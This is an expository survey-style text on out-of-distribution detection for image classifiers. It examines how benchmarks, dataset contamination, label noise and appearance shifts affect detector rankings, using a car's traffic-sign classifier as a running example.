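If no score works best everywhere, a developer needs a way to choose one without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will come. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used a simple model to shortlist scores from eight measurements of neural collapse that require only training data. They trained it on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18, another convolutional design. The average gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 scores was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice. Part of that advantage comes from the size of the shortlists, which held about eight scores each, and a developer would still have to pick one. Random shortlists of the same size did worse on ResNet-18, but they did about as well as the predicted ones on fine-tuned ViTs and a set of 47 ImageNet models.

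## Why detectors score well on laboratory benchmarks

An OOD benchmark usually combines two datasets that other researchers made for other purposes. One supplies the training images and the familiar test images, and the other supplies the unfamiliar test images. Hendrycks and Gimpel established this practice in 2016. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, earlier data on anomalies were often poor or proprietary, and reusing public datasets made evaluation easier. Each image counts as in-distribution or OOD according to the dataset it came from, so nobody has to judge the images one by one.

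### From two datasets to one figure

A classic benchmark uses CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN (Street View House Numbers) as the OOD data. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 include airplanes, birds and trucks, while SVHN contains small crops of digits on house fronts. The researcher trains a classifier on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, then computes a score for, say, 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images and about 26,000 house numbers. The AUROC is the share of the roughly 234 million possible pairs, each with one image from either dataset, in which the house number scores higher. With these dataset sizes, there are nearly three OOD images for each familiar one. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) used equal numbers instead. The AUROC does not depend on the mix, but either mix contains far more OOD inputs than a vehicle would meet on the road.

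The two datasets look very different. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) calls them trivially separable and reports that a single normal distribution competes well with modern generative models as a detector. Some methods still fail. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 gave systematically higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Likelihood ratios, which compare the densities from two generative models, do better, and *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) lists an AUROC of 93% for them in its comparison.

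Even a good result on this pair can depend on an incidental property such as brightness. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports the effect of making the house numbers darker or lighter. One version of the likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 0.947 at normal brightness, 0.995 at a fifth of normal and 0.312 at 1.8 times normal. Another version had 0.913, 0.296 and 0.749 at the same three levels. The first version was better at normal brightness but much worse on the lightest images, although the digits were the same throughout.

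One pair of datasets is therefore a narrow basis for ranking detectors, and researchers used to choose their own. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed the settings of more than 100 papers in *OpenOOD v1.5* and found no consistent choice of datasets. The first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), brought nine benchmarks into one code base. Version 1.5 specifies the datasets for four standard benchmarks and covers about 40 methods.

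For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects. The far-OOD group consists of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet-1K, the usual ImageNet dataset of a thousand classes, the near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from a larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-checked images. The far group contains textures, plants from the nature-observation site iNaturalist, and a varied set called OpenImage-O. These are the average AUROCs for some of the scores, in percent:

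| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

On ImageNet, ASH beats the softmax by 10.5 points on the far sets but only 2.2 on the near ones. ViM and nearest neighbours also beat the softmax on the far sets but do worse than it on the near ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because earlier researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far-OOD data. However, "near" and "far" mean different things on different benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR datasets by content. The thousand ImageNet classes are too varied for that, so they grouped those OOD sets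 by how well detectors did on them, which makes the near group harder by definition. On CIFAR-100, the softmax scored slightly higher on the near sets (80.3%) than on the far ones (77.8%).

### Help that comes with the test set

The simplest reason is that benchmarks separate familiar inputs sharply from unfamiliar ones. In the earlier example of ten image patches, removing the foreign sign that resembles a European one and the sign in dense fog would raise the AUROC from 0.875 to 1 without any change to the detector. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, found that the choice of OOD setting affected results more than the choice of method. The easy cases may also be the least relevant. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tests a plant-disease classifier on cars, textures and flowers, and describes flowers as the most important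 of the three in practice.

Two datasets usually also differ in ways unrelated to their classes. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) points out that low-level image statistics are enough to tell scenes, numbers or noise from ordinary object photographs. Resizing can add another difference. To match CIFAR, researchers shrink large photographs to 32 by 32 pixels. The crudest method keeps only one pixel from each block, which means every eighth pixel in a row for a picture 256 pixels wide. This turns fine detail into jagged noise, and a detector can respond to that noise regardless of what the picture shows.

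*CSI* (2020) found such noise in resized versions of ImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scenes, which were among the most popular OOD sets. A simple image statistic detected both sets, but not after the images were resized properly. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) resized LSUN with several routines, and the same detectors' results varied widely. The crudest routine gave unusually low miss rates. OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out the faulty sets, which date back to the ODIN paper, but resized scenes remain in use. *TASTE* (2026) describes LSUN and a similar set, iSUN, as standard practice, and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) also tests on both. Whether such images still carry the noise depends on how they were resized.

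Most benchmark photographs show one main object near the centre, as the training images did. Detectors can be more sensitive to this framing than the classifier is. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier recognised the bird in both versions, with almost complete confidence in the original and 98% confidence in the zoomed one. The detector ViM ranked the original as more familiar than 99% of a set of images from unknown classes, but ranked the zoomed version above only 61.6% of them. This is a single image, but framing also varies on a car, where the first stage of the software crops every sign a little differently.

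Tuning on OOD images also helps detectors score well. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for training or tuning detectors on the same OOD images used to test them. OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside tuning images whose classes do not occur in the test, such as 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR benchmarks, but they still come from the same collection as some of the test images. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) had already proposed a stricter scheme with three datasets: one familiar, one for tuning and a different one for the test. The tuning and test sets differ because the outliers met in use may not resemble those available beforehand.

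The results for outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 show how much it can matter that training outliers resemble test outliers. OpenOOD v1.5 took its training outliers from ImageNet classes that do not appear in the test, but these images look much like the Tiny ImageNet images in the near group. Outlier exposure raised AUROC from the softmax baseline's 80.3% to 88.3% on the near sets, and from 77.8% to 81.4% on the far sets. Several detectors that used no outlier data scored above 81.4% on the far sets.

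Testing on separate photographs also makes a result look more certain than it would be on video, though it does not raise the AUROC itself. With 9,000 independent familiar images, a false-alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.23 percentage points. If the 9,000 images were 30 frames each of 300 signs, and the detector treated all frames of a sign alike, there would be only 300 independent results, with a standard error of 1.26 points. A test on separate photographs also cannot show whether false alarms come singly or last for the whole approach to a sign, which matters for a car.

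### New classes without a new look

Yang and colleagues built the ImageNet-OOD dataset to measure how much detectors respond to new classes when the images otherwise look alike. They drew the new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains the thousand ImageNet classes, so the new and familiar images had been collected in the same way. They removed the thousand classes and every broader or narrower category, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all living things, because biological and everyday categories overlap in confusing ways. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person can tell from the familiar ones and 6 hours removing images with doubtful labels, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

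The researchers compared the average AUROCs of nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, with OpenImage-O as a second OOD set. Max-Cosine is related to the maximum logit, and ASH-B is a variant of ASH.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 |
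| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 |

ASH-B beat the softmax baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but scored slightly below it on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beat the baseline by more than 0.9 points. OpenImage-O differs from ImageNet in its source as well as its classes, so much of the newer detectors' advantage on OpenImage-O may come from differences in how the images look rather than from unfamiliar classes.

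A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers matched images of new classes from ImageNet-OOD with images of familiar objects in unusual styles, so that both groups were equally far from ImageNet, as measured by a separate network's features. Energy, ViM and ReAct were better at flagging the unusual styles than the new classes. Some of this sensitivity doesn't require training. On five networks with random weights, for which no image can be familiar, the detectors should have performed at chance. They did so on ImageNet-OOD, but scored blurred ImageNet photographs as less familiar than ordinary ones and noisy photographs as more familiar.

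The maximum logit's small remaining gain over the softmax comes from how it scores images that the classifier gets wrong. A test for new classes treats a photograph of a known class as in-distribution even if the classifier misreads it, so flagging a 30 sign that was read as 80 counts as a false alarm. A detector can therefore improve its AUROC by giving such mistakes more familiar scores, and the maximum logit did this. It ranked the OOD images almost exactly as the softmax did and was slightly worse on correctly classified photographs. When the researchers counted misread images among those to catch, the softmax led the maximum logit by 86.9% to 84.1% and also beat every other detector. Yang and colleagues extend the explanation to newer detectors in general, but their direct comparison of rankings covers only the maximum logit.

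### Familiar objects in the OOD set

Labelling errors also affect the score, because a detector that correctly accepts a familiar object is marked wrong if the image is labelled OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the popular OOD sets for ImageNet. They found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but in only 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from the iNaturalist plants. In some cases the classes overlapped, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In others the object was incidental, such as a zebra among the images of striped textures.

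The effect on FPR95 is easy to calculate if the contaminating images score like ordinary familiar ones. At the FPR95 threshold, the detector accepts 95% of familiar images. If a share $c$ of the supposed OOD set is really in-distribution, and $m$ is the miss rate on the rest, then

$$\text{measured FPR95}=(1-c)\,m+0.95\,c.$$

For Species, with $c=0.57$, a perfect detector would still have a measured miss rate of 54%. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, FPR95 for Species on a vision transformer fell by 25.6 points for the softmax detector and 33.2 for Mahalanobis. The contamination had made detectors look worse than they were, and the effect was larger for the better detector.

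It also complicates the OpenOOD v1.5 results, because SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. If 41.6% of its images are familiar and detectors score them like in-distribution images, the highest possible AUROC on it is $0.584+0.416\times0.5$, or about 79%. Wrong labels may therefore explain part of the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same near and far groups.

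The researchers built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a replacement. They checked every image and sorted the 5,879 they kept into 64 classes, so that they could see failures on particular classes that a good average would hide. The best combination of detector and model, Mahalanobis on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble sea lions, a class in the training data. It also missed 84% of donuts, which it tended to confuse with bagels. The researchers also ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images that any detector ought to reject. ViM and Mahalanobis each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 models. On a modern convolutional network, both accepted every plain black image, the kind of input a car might get from a covered camera.

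On the pretrained transformer, Mahalanobis and ViM clearly beat the softmax on NINCO, whereas no detector gained much on ImageNet-OOD. Pretraining may have produced better features. But most NINCO classes come from outside ImageNet, and Yang and colleagues warn that such images may also differ in appearance. Because the two studies used different models, comparing them does not show which explanation matters more. Both datasets are now more widely used, for example in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

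### What controlled tests are good for

A controlled benchmark is a good way to find out what a detector responds to. In a road recording, brightness, framing and the type of sign would all change together, so nobody could tell which of them set off an alarm. Shared datasets also let researchers compare detectors on the same images and repeat each other's results. A bad result can reveal a fault that matters on the road, since a detector that accepts black images in the laboratory will probably accept them in a car. A good result is weaker evidence, because it may depend on laboratory conditions that are absent on the road.

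Newer benchmarks are still controlled but remove more of the incidental differences. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, used a prototype industrial sorting machine to take 3.1 million images of 444 classes. They defined levels of difficulty from near to far and tested 22 detectors. Because one machine took all the images, a detector is less likely to succeed by recognising a different camera.

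*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) takes its OOD images from ImageNet's validation set, which other benchmarks use as in-distribution data. A relabelling project had found that some images in that set belonged to none of the thousand classes, and the researchers kept 655 that clearly belong to some other class. No combination of classifier and detector had an FPR95 below 51%. By this measure, the set was 3.8 times as hard as NINCO for the leading supervised detectors. But annotation errors put these images in ImageNet, so many of them probably resemble a familiar class closely enough to mislead a person. For the car, they are more like the foreign sign that almost matches a European one than like a typical roadside object.

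## What realistic conditions do to the same detectors

A detector in a car has to accept familiar signs in rain, at dusk or partly covered by stickers, and still flag unfamiliar ones. Most benchmarks test this only in part, because their familiar test images look like the training images. Their classifiers are also trained on carefully checked labels, and many of their OOD images are easy for a person to tell from the known classes. Several research groups have tested detectors under harder conditions, usually changing one condition at a time. Some simulated these conditions with software, while others used images from industrial or medical equipment.

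### Known classes that look different

OpenOOD v1.5 includes a harder test called full-spectrum detection. It uses the same OOD images but adds changed images of known classes, which the detector must accept. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 images with artificial corruptions, images of the objects in other styles (ImageNet-R), and a newly collected version of the ordinary test photographs (ImageNet-V2). The softmax detector's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near-OOD sets and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far-OOD sets. Most detectors lost more than 10% on the near-OOD sets. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

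These averages understate the problem, because nearly half of the familiar images in the full-spectrum test are still ordinary ones. ImageNet-R holds 30,000 images and ImageNet-V2 holds 10,000, so there are 50,000 changed images and 45,000 ordinary ones. The AUROC on the whole set is the weighted average of the AUROCs on its two parts. For the softmax on the near sets, the AUROC on the changed images alone is therefore about

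$$\frac{95\times 60.8-45\times 76.0}{50}\approx 47\%,$$

which is slightly worse than chance. A changed picture of a known object looked at least as unfamiliar to this detector as a clean picture of an unknown one.

Some of these alarms may not be mistakes. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person would not call a blurred dog something new, and that rejecting such images throws away answers the classifier could have got right. But the classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 54% on the full-spectrum set. By the same arithmetic, it labelled only about 35% of the changed images correctly, so most of the answers lost to an alarm would have been wrong. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, describe an intermediate rule called failure detection, which counts a changed image as in-distribution only if the classifier labels it correctly. Some tests on driving images add weather effects to familiar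 scenes and count the results as OOD, which is the opposite of full-spectrum testing.

Variation that doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy can still make a detector less reliable. Suppose that in clear weather the detector's scores for familiar signs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, while scores for foreign signs have a mean of 0.50 and the same standard deviation. Rain adds 0.15 to the scores of familiar signs, although the classifier still reads all of them correctly. The developer wants one threshold for all weather.

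| Threshold | False alarms, clear | False alarms, rain | Foreign signs missed, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.364, set in clear weather | 5% | 44% | 9% |
| 0.514, set in rain | Under 1% | 5% | 56% |

With the first threshold, the car would reject almost half of the wet signs that it had read correctly. With the second, it would miss most foreign signs on a clear day. The AUROC makes the problem look smaller, because it drops only from 0.98 in clear weather to 0.92 when half of the familiar signs are wet.

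A car with a rain sensor could switch between the two thresholds. If rain also added 0.15 to the scores of foreign signs, switching would restore the original error rates in both kinds of weather. The developer can't use full-spectrum tests to check whether this would work, because they change the familiar images but not the OOD images, whereas real rain wets all the signs.

*Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Reliable?* (Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou, 2022) reports the largest loss in this part of the literature, with leading methods dropping by up to 45%. That figure is a fall in AUROC, in percentage points, for one method on one dataset. The researchers treated one CIFAR-10 class at a time as familiar and the other nine as OOD, then added copies of the familiar test images that they had rotated by a quarter turn, flipped, cropped or recoloured. The average AUROC of CSI, a detector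 from the 2020 paper of that name, fell from 94.3% to 49.0%. Four detectors that used features from pretrained networks lost between 6 and 19 points with these alterations, and between 1 and 13 points with simulated noise, blur and weather instead.

CSI did badly because its training uses strongly altered copies of the familiar images, such as rotated ones, as examples of OOD images. This helps it find a tight boundary around the familiar class, but it also means that a rotated image of a cat counts as OOD by design.

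The size of the drop is doubtful. For cats, the paper lists a fall in AUROC from 86.6% to 1.5%, but it also says the test set contains the unaltered cats along with five altered copies of each. Even if the detector had scored every altered cat as more anomalous than every OOD image, the unaltered cats would have kept the AUROC at about 14%. The figures for birds and frogs have the same problem. A large loss is still plausible, because CSI fell from 89.8% to 52.1% in a smaller test that rotated only the airplane class by a quarter turn. Another detector in that test, FITYMI, fell only from 99.2% to 94.6%.

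Whether an alteration is harmless also depends on the task. Mirroring an image doesn't change the correct label for a cat, but it turns a "keep right" sign into a "keep left" sign.

Two fairly simple measures made detectors more stable. The first is to train the classifier on more varied images. AugMix, a training method that blends several altered copies of each image, raised the full-spectrum AUROC on the near sets by 2.4 points for the softmax and by 8.5 points for SHE. SHE, which compares an image's features with the average for its predicted class, then reached 69.7%, the best result on these sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make a network rely more on features that belong to the class and less on incidental ones. On the far sets, however, AugMix left SHE's result unchanged at about 83%.

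The second measure is to scale each feature vector to length 1 before computing distances. In Khazaie and colleagues' tests on the altered CIFAR-10 images, this raised the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector on ResNet-152, a convolutional network, from 68.4% to 90.9%. A large vision transformer reached 93.9% without scaling and gained almost nothing from it. The same transformer lost less than 0.1 points on altered images from 30 ImageNet classes, but this result is less impressive because the transformer had learned its features from ImageNet, including those classes.

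These alterations are all simulated or taken from existing image collections, not recorded from a working system. Software can add fog to a picture, but it may not reproduce everything that changes on a foggy road, such as the distance at which the car first detects a sign. On driving images with simulated weather and adversarial attacks, detectors based on feature distances have held up better than those based on reconstruction error.

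### Wrong labels in the training data

People who label training images make mistakes, such as reading a distant 30 sign as an 80. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) measured how such mistakes affect post-hoc detectors. They used real errors where they could. Three crowd workers had relabelled every CIFAR-10 image. Taking the majority vote gave 9% wrong labels, and using a wrong label whenever any worker gave one raised this to 40%. Clothing1M, a set of pictures from shopping websites, had 38% wrong labels in the version they used. They also made synthetic versions with the same error rates, trained 396 classifiers, and ran 20 detectors on each. The test images always had clean labels.

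When 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC across all models fell by more than 5%. The table gives each detector's result on data with real label errors, using the network on which it did best. GRAM, which the earlier comparisons left out, checks whether correlations between features at several layers lie in the range seen on familiar data.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | Clothing1M, 38% wrong |
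|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 91.0 | 89.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 91.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| Energy | 91.3 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 85.2 | 76.3 |
| Softmax | 91.3 | 85.2 | 82.5 | 77.6 | 66.0 |

Every detector in the table fell below its clean result on CIFAR-10. On Clothing1M, the three detectors that use features stayed within about 2 points of their clean results or improved on them, while energy lost 9 points and softmax lost 12.

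The explanation starts from the classifier's own mistakes. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on familiar images, the overall AUROC splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}=a\,A_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{right}}$ is the AUROC for correctly classified familiar images against OOD images, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for misclassified ones. For the softmax, the median $A_{\text{wrong}}$ was about 0.5, so the detector typically separated misclassified familiar images from OOD images no better than chance. If $A_{\text{right}}$ is 0.96 and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 0.5, the overall AUROC is 0.94 at 95% accuracy. If wrong labels lower the accuracy to 70%, the overall AUROC drops to 0.82, even though $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ have not changed.

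This also explains why more accurate classifiers often seem to have better detectors. Higher accuracy gives $A_{\text{wrong}}$ less weight but does not improve it. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found little or no correlation between $A_{\text{wrong}}$ and accuracy for any method. Only four detectors had a median $A_{\text{wrong}}$ of 0.6 or more: GRAM, ViM, Mahalanobis and a multi-layer version of Mahalanobis. All four use features, so they depend less on which class the network predicts.

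Labelling errors spread at random over all images generally did more damage than the same share of real errors. If people mislabel mainly small or dirty signs, a network can learn to be less confident about those and stay confident about the rest. Random errors have no such pattern, so the network becomes less confident about all familiar signs, which makes them harder to separate from unfamiliar ones. Stopping training early, before the network had memorised the wrong labels, helped almost every detector.

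GRAM's good results depend on ResNet-18, a convolutional network. On the two other designs in the study, GRAM and the multi-layer Mahalanobis score often did worse than chance. The researchers also ran a harder test with networks pretrained on ImageNet, in which the detectors had to separate known bird species or aircraft models from unknown ones. With synthetic errors in 10% or 20% of the labels, detection got worse here too, and none of the 20 methods separated the classifier's mistakes well from the new classes.

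### Small differences on a sorting machine

New classes can also be hard to detect because they resemble the known ones. *ICONIC-444*, the dataset from a prototype sorting machine, can be used to test this on physical objects. A 4K camera photographed each object once, in free fall, against a blue background. The equipment is almost identical to that of working sorting machines, but the conditions are better controlled than in a food plant because the lighting is constant and the researchers cleaned the machine after each class.

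Krumpl and colleagues defined four tasks, which range from telling 7 kinds of almond product apart to sorting 324 kinds of food. The classifiers were right 93% to 96% of the time. The near-OOD images show other foods, and the far-OOD images show things that don't belong in food, such as glass and stones. An "extreme" group consists of ordinary photographs from ImageNet and similar collections. These are the miss rates for some of the detectors, averaged over all four tasks and two network designs:

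| Detector | Near, FPR95 | Near, FPR99 | Far, FPR95 | Extreme, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 54.6% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8% | 65.5% | 33.6% | 18.9% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 66.8% | 32.4% | 15.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2% | 68.3% | 36.9% | 20.4% |
| Energy | 59.8% | 78.7% | 48.6% | 55.5% |
| ASH-S | 62.5% | 83.1% | 49.6% | 55.7% |
| Softmax | 68.8% | 87.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

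FPR99 is the share of unfamiliar inputs a detector misses when it is set to accept 99% of familiar ones. Krumpl and colleagues propose it because a plant can't usually afford to throw away 5% of its good product. At this setting, even GRAM missed more than half of the near-OOD objects, despite an AUROC of 88% on the same images. A similar argument applies to a car that reads hundreds of signs on a trip. It would reject 10 of every 200 familiar signs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 2 at a rate of 1%.

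On the almond task, GRAM wrongly accepted 93% of rye flakes and 79% of blanched peanuts, which look like some of the almond products. It also accepted 32% of one kind of glass shard, which it confused with almond shells of a similar shape. But it accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts too, which a person would easily tell from almonds.

Images in the extreme group, such as landscapes, should be the easiest for a food classifier to reject. GRAM caught nearly all of them, but the energy detector missed more than half. Its AUROC was also lower on this group (69%) than on the near-OOD foods (78%). Energy depends only on the logits, so the detector does not flag a landscape that produces a large logit.

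Krumpl and colleagues attribute the feature-based methods' lead to the data. Each class on the sorting machine varies little and always appears in the same setting, so its features form a coherent group, and an input's distance from that group is easy to measure. ImageNet classes vary much more. Methods that alter the activations, such as ASH, were often designed around tests on ImageNet, and their advantage did not carry over to the sorting data. Larger networks did not clearly improve detection on the near and far groups.

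### Smoke, scanners and other diseases

Changes occur naturally in medical images, so researchers don't have to simulate them. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) built three benchmarks from 14 medical datasets and ran 24 post-hoc detectors on them. For each benchmark, they trained a classifier on one dataset and sorted the other images into three groups by the kind of change.

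| Training task | Same classes, changed appearance | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing cells on stained tissue slides | Other scanners | Other cancer types, some from dogs | Cell samples from other medical uses |
| Instruments in gallbladder surgery | Smoke in the picture | Different instruments, other operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI | Another scanner, another MRI setting | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | Heart and abdomen |

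The surgical benchmark is the closest to the fogged traffic sign. Surgeons seal tissue with heat, which produces smoke that hides the instruments. The classifier learned only from frames without smoke, so medium and heavy smoke are new to it, but the correct label for each instrument stays the same. All the frames for this comparison come from six operations at one hospital. The researchers left out videos from two other hospitals so that differences in equipment would not be mistaken for an effect of smoke.

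Gutbrod and colleagues disagree with the full-spectrum rule and argue that a test should measure separately whether the detector flags a change in appearance and whether the classifier still works despite it. Medical training data are often scarce or protected by privacy rules, so a developer may be unable to make the classifier robust to smoke or a new scanner. An alarm that sends the image to a doctor is then more useful than a detector trained to ignore the change. The same reasoning could apply to a traffic sign that is rare in the training data. It is weaker for rain, since a manufacturer can collect as many images of wet signs as it needs.

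The CT scans are hard to classify as either covariate shift or near-OOD. They come from the same people as the MRI scans, and the diagnosis does not change, so by a strict definition this is only a covariate shift. However, brain shrinkage, one of the signs of Alzheimer's disease, is harder to see on CT, and a classifier trained on MRI can't be expected to read such images. The researchers therefore count a change this large as near-OOD. They ask whether the classifier can reasonably be expected to be unreliable, which is more practical than asking only whether the label still exists.

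The results on natural images did not carry over to these benchmarks. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that a developer who chooses a detector for medical use based on its performance on natural images will probably miss a better one. They also cite an earlier competition, the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge, which used brain MRI and abdominal CT scans with artificial alterations and unseen diseases. Results varied widely between types of anomaly, and no method was robust enough for immediate clinical use.

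### Do the rankings carry over?

GRAM is an extreme example of how much a detector's rank can change. Its AUROC was 8 points higher than the softmax's on the near-OOD foods (88.1% against 79.9%), but 14 points lower on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5 (61.7% against 76.0%).

Even results on the same training data can disagree. For CIFAR-10 with clean labels, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report 94.5% for GRAM, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 58.7% on near sets and 71.7% on far ones. The first figure is for the best of several networks, and the two teams used different OOD images and averaged their results differently. These differences affected GRAM far more than the softmax baseline, which scored 91.3% in the first study and 88.0% (near) and 90.7% (far) in the second.

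Detector performance also depends on the network design. ASH and ReAct were the two best post-hoc detectors on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, but both did much worse on transformers. The relative Mahalanobis score suited transformers better. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ImageNet models in *One Model, Many Behaviors* and found that the training recipe can change the ranking of detectors even when the network design is fixed.

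Detectors that use features did better than those that use only the output in several of these settings: with wrong labels, on the sorting machine, and on medical images. They might also suit the sign classifier, because its inputs are crops of single objects with standard shapes, which are more like the sorting-machine images than like ImageNet. But weather and distance change how a traffic sign looks far more than an almond's appearance varies under constant light, so the developer would still have to compare detectors on the car's own recordings.

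That comparison may not stay valid for long. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, in *Why Out-of-Distribution detection experiments are not reliable* (2023), report that details such as the random seed or the split between training and test data can significantly alter how well a detector works on a classifier, even when the classifier's accuracy doesn't change. If the manufacturer retrains the sign classifier for a software update, the detector needs a new test even if the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

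## Why an unfamiliar input need not look unfamiliar to the model

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that no score from a classifier trained only on in-distribution data can reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs, so a better score alone would not reliably fix the poor results seen under realistic conditions. Training optimizes a classifier to separate its own classes from each other and does not require it to learn what separates all of them from other inputs. Its features and its uncertainty both result from that training. An input from a new source can therefore have ordinary features and a confident label, and a detector that uses only those cannot tell it from a familiar input.

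Suppose the European sign classifier is given a round weight-limit sign that reads "30t", a sign that is not one of its classes. The speed limits it was trained on are all numbers in red circles, so the digits are enough to tell them apart, and the letter "t" never helped during training. If the network ignores the letter, it computes nearly the same features as for a speed limit of 30 and confidently assigns the same label. The letter is visible in the image, but the network discards it before the detector computes a score.

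### Features that leave out the difference

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. The model's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

The three-class example favours the argument because its classes are so different that the network can separate them with crude features. A network that also had to tell cats from foxes would probably need finer features, and some of those might also distinguish dogs. The sign classifier has to learn more detail than the three-class network because many of its 43 classes are similar.

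Li and colleagues tested two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. For each network they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both ImageNet and OOD images, an advantage no real detector has. On the harder OOD sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate held-out ImageNet images from held-out OOD images. The researchers call the amount by which its AUROC falls short of 1 "irreducible error".

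The name "oracle" is too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. If familiar features formed a ball and unfamiliar ones a shell around it, the oracle would do no better than chance, while a Mahalanobis detector would separate them perfectly. The oracle is a useful estimate of what the features contain, but some detectors can outperform it.

Even when the features contain the difference, irrelevant variation can make it hard to detect with a distance score. Suppose one class has 512 features that behave like independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar image averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. If unfamiliar images differ in one feature, by three standard deviations, their average distance is only 9 higher. The AUROC is about 0.58, compared with 0.97 for a detector that uses only that feature.

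Li and colleagues measured this loss by giving the Mahalanobis detector some of the oracle's advantage. They computed the principal directions of the familiar and OOD features combined, then kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number performed best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, on the transformers, closed almost the whole gap to the oracle. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data, gave little or no improvement on the transformers.

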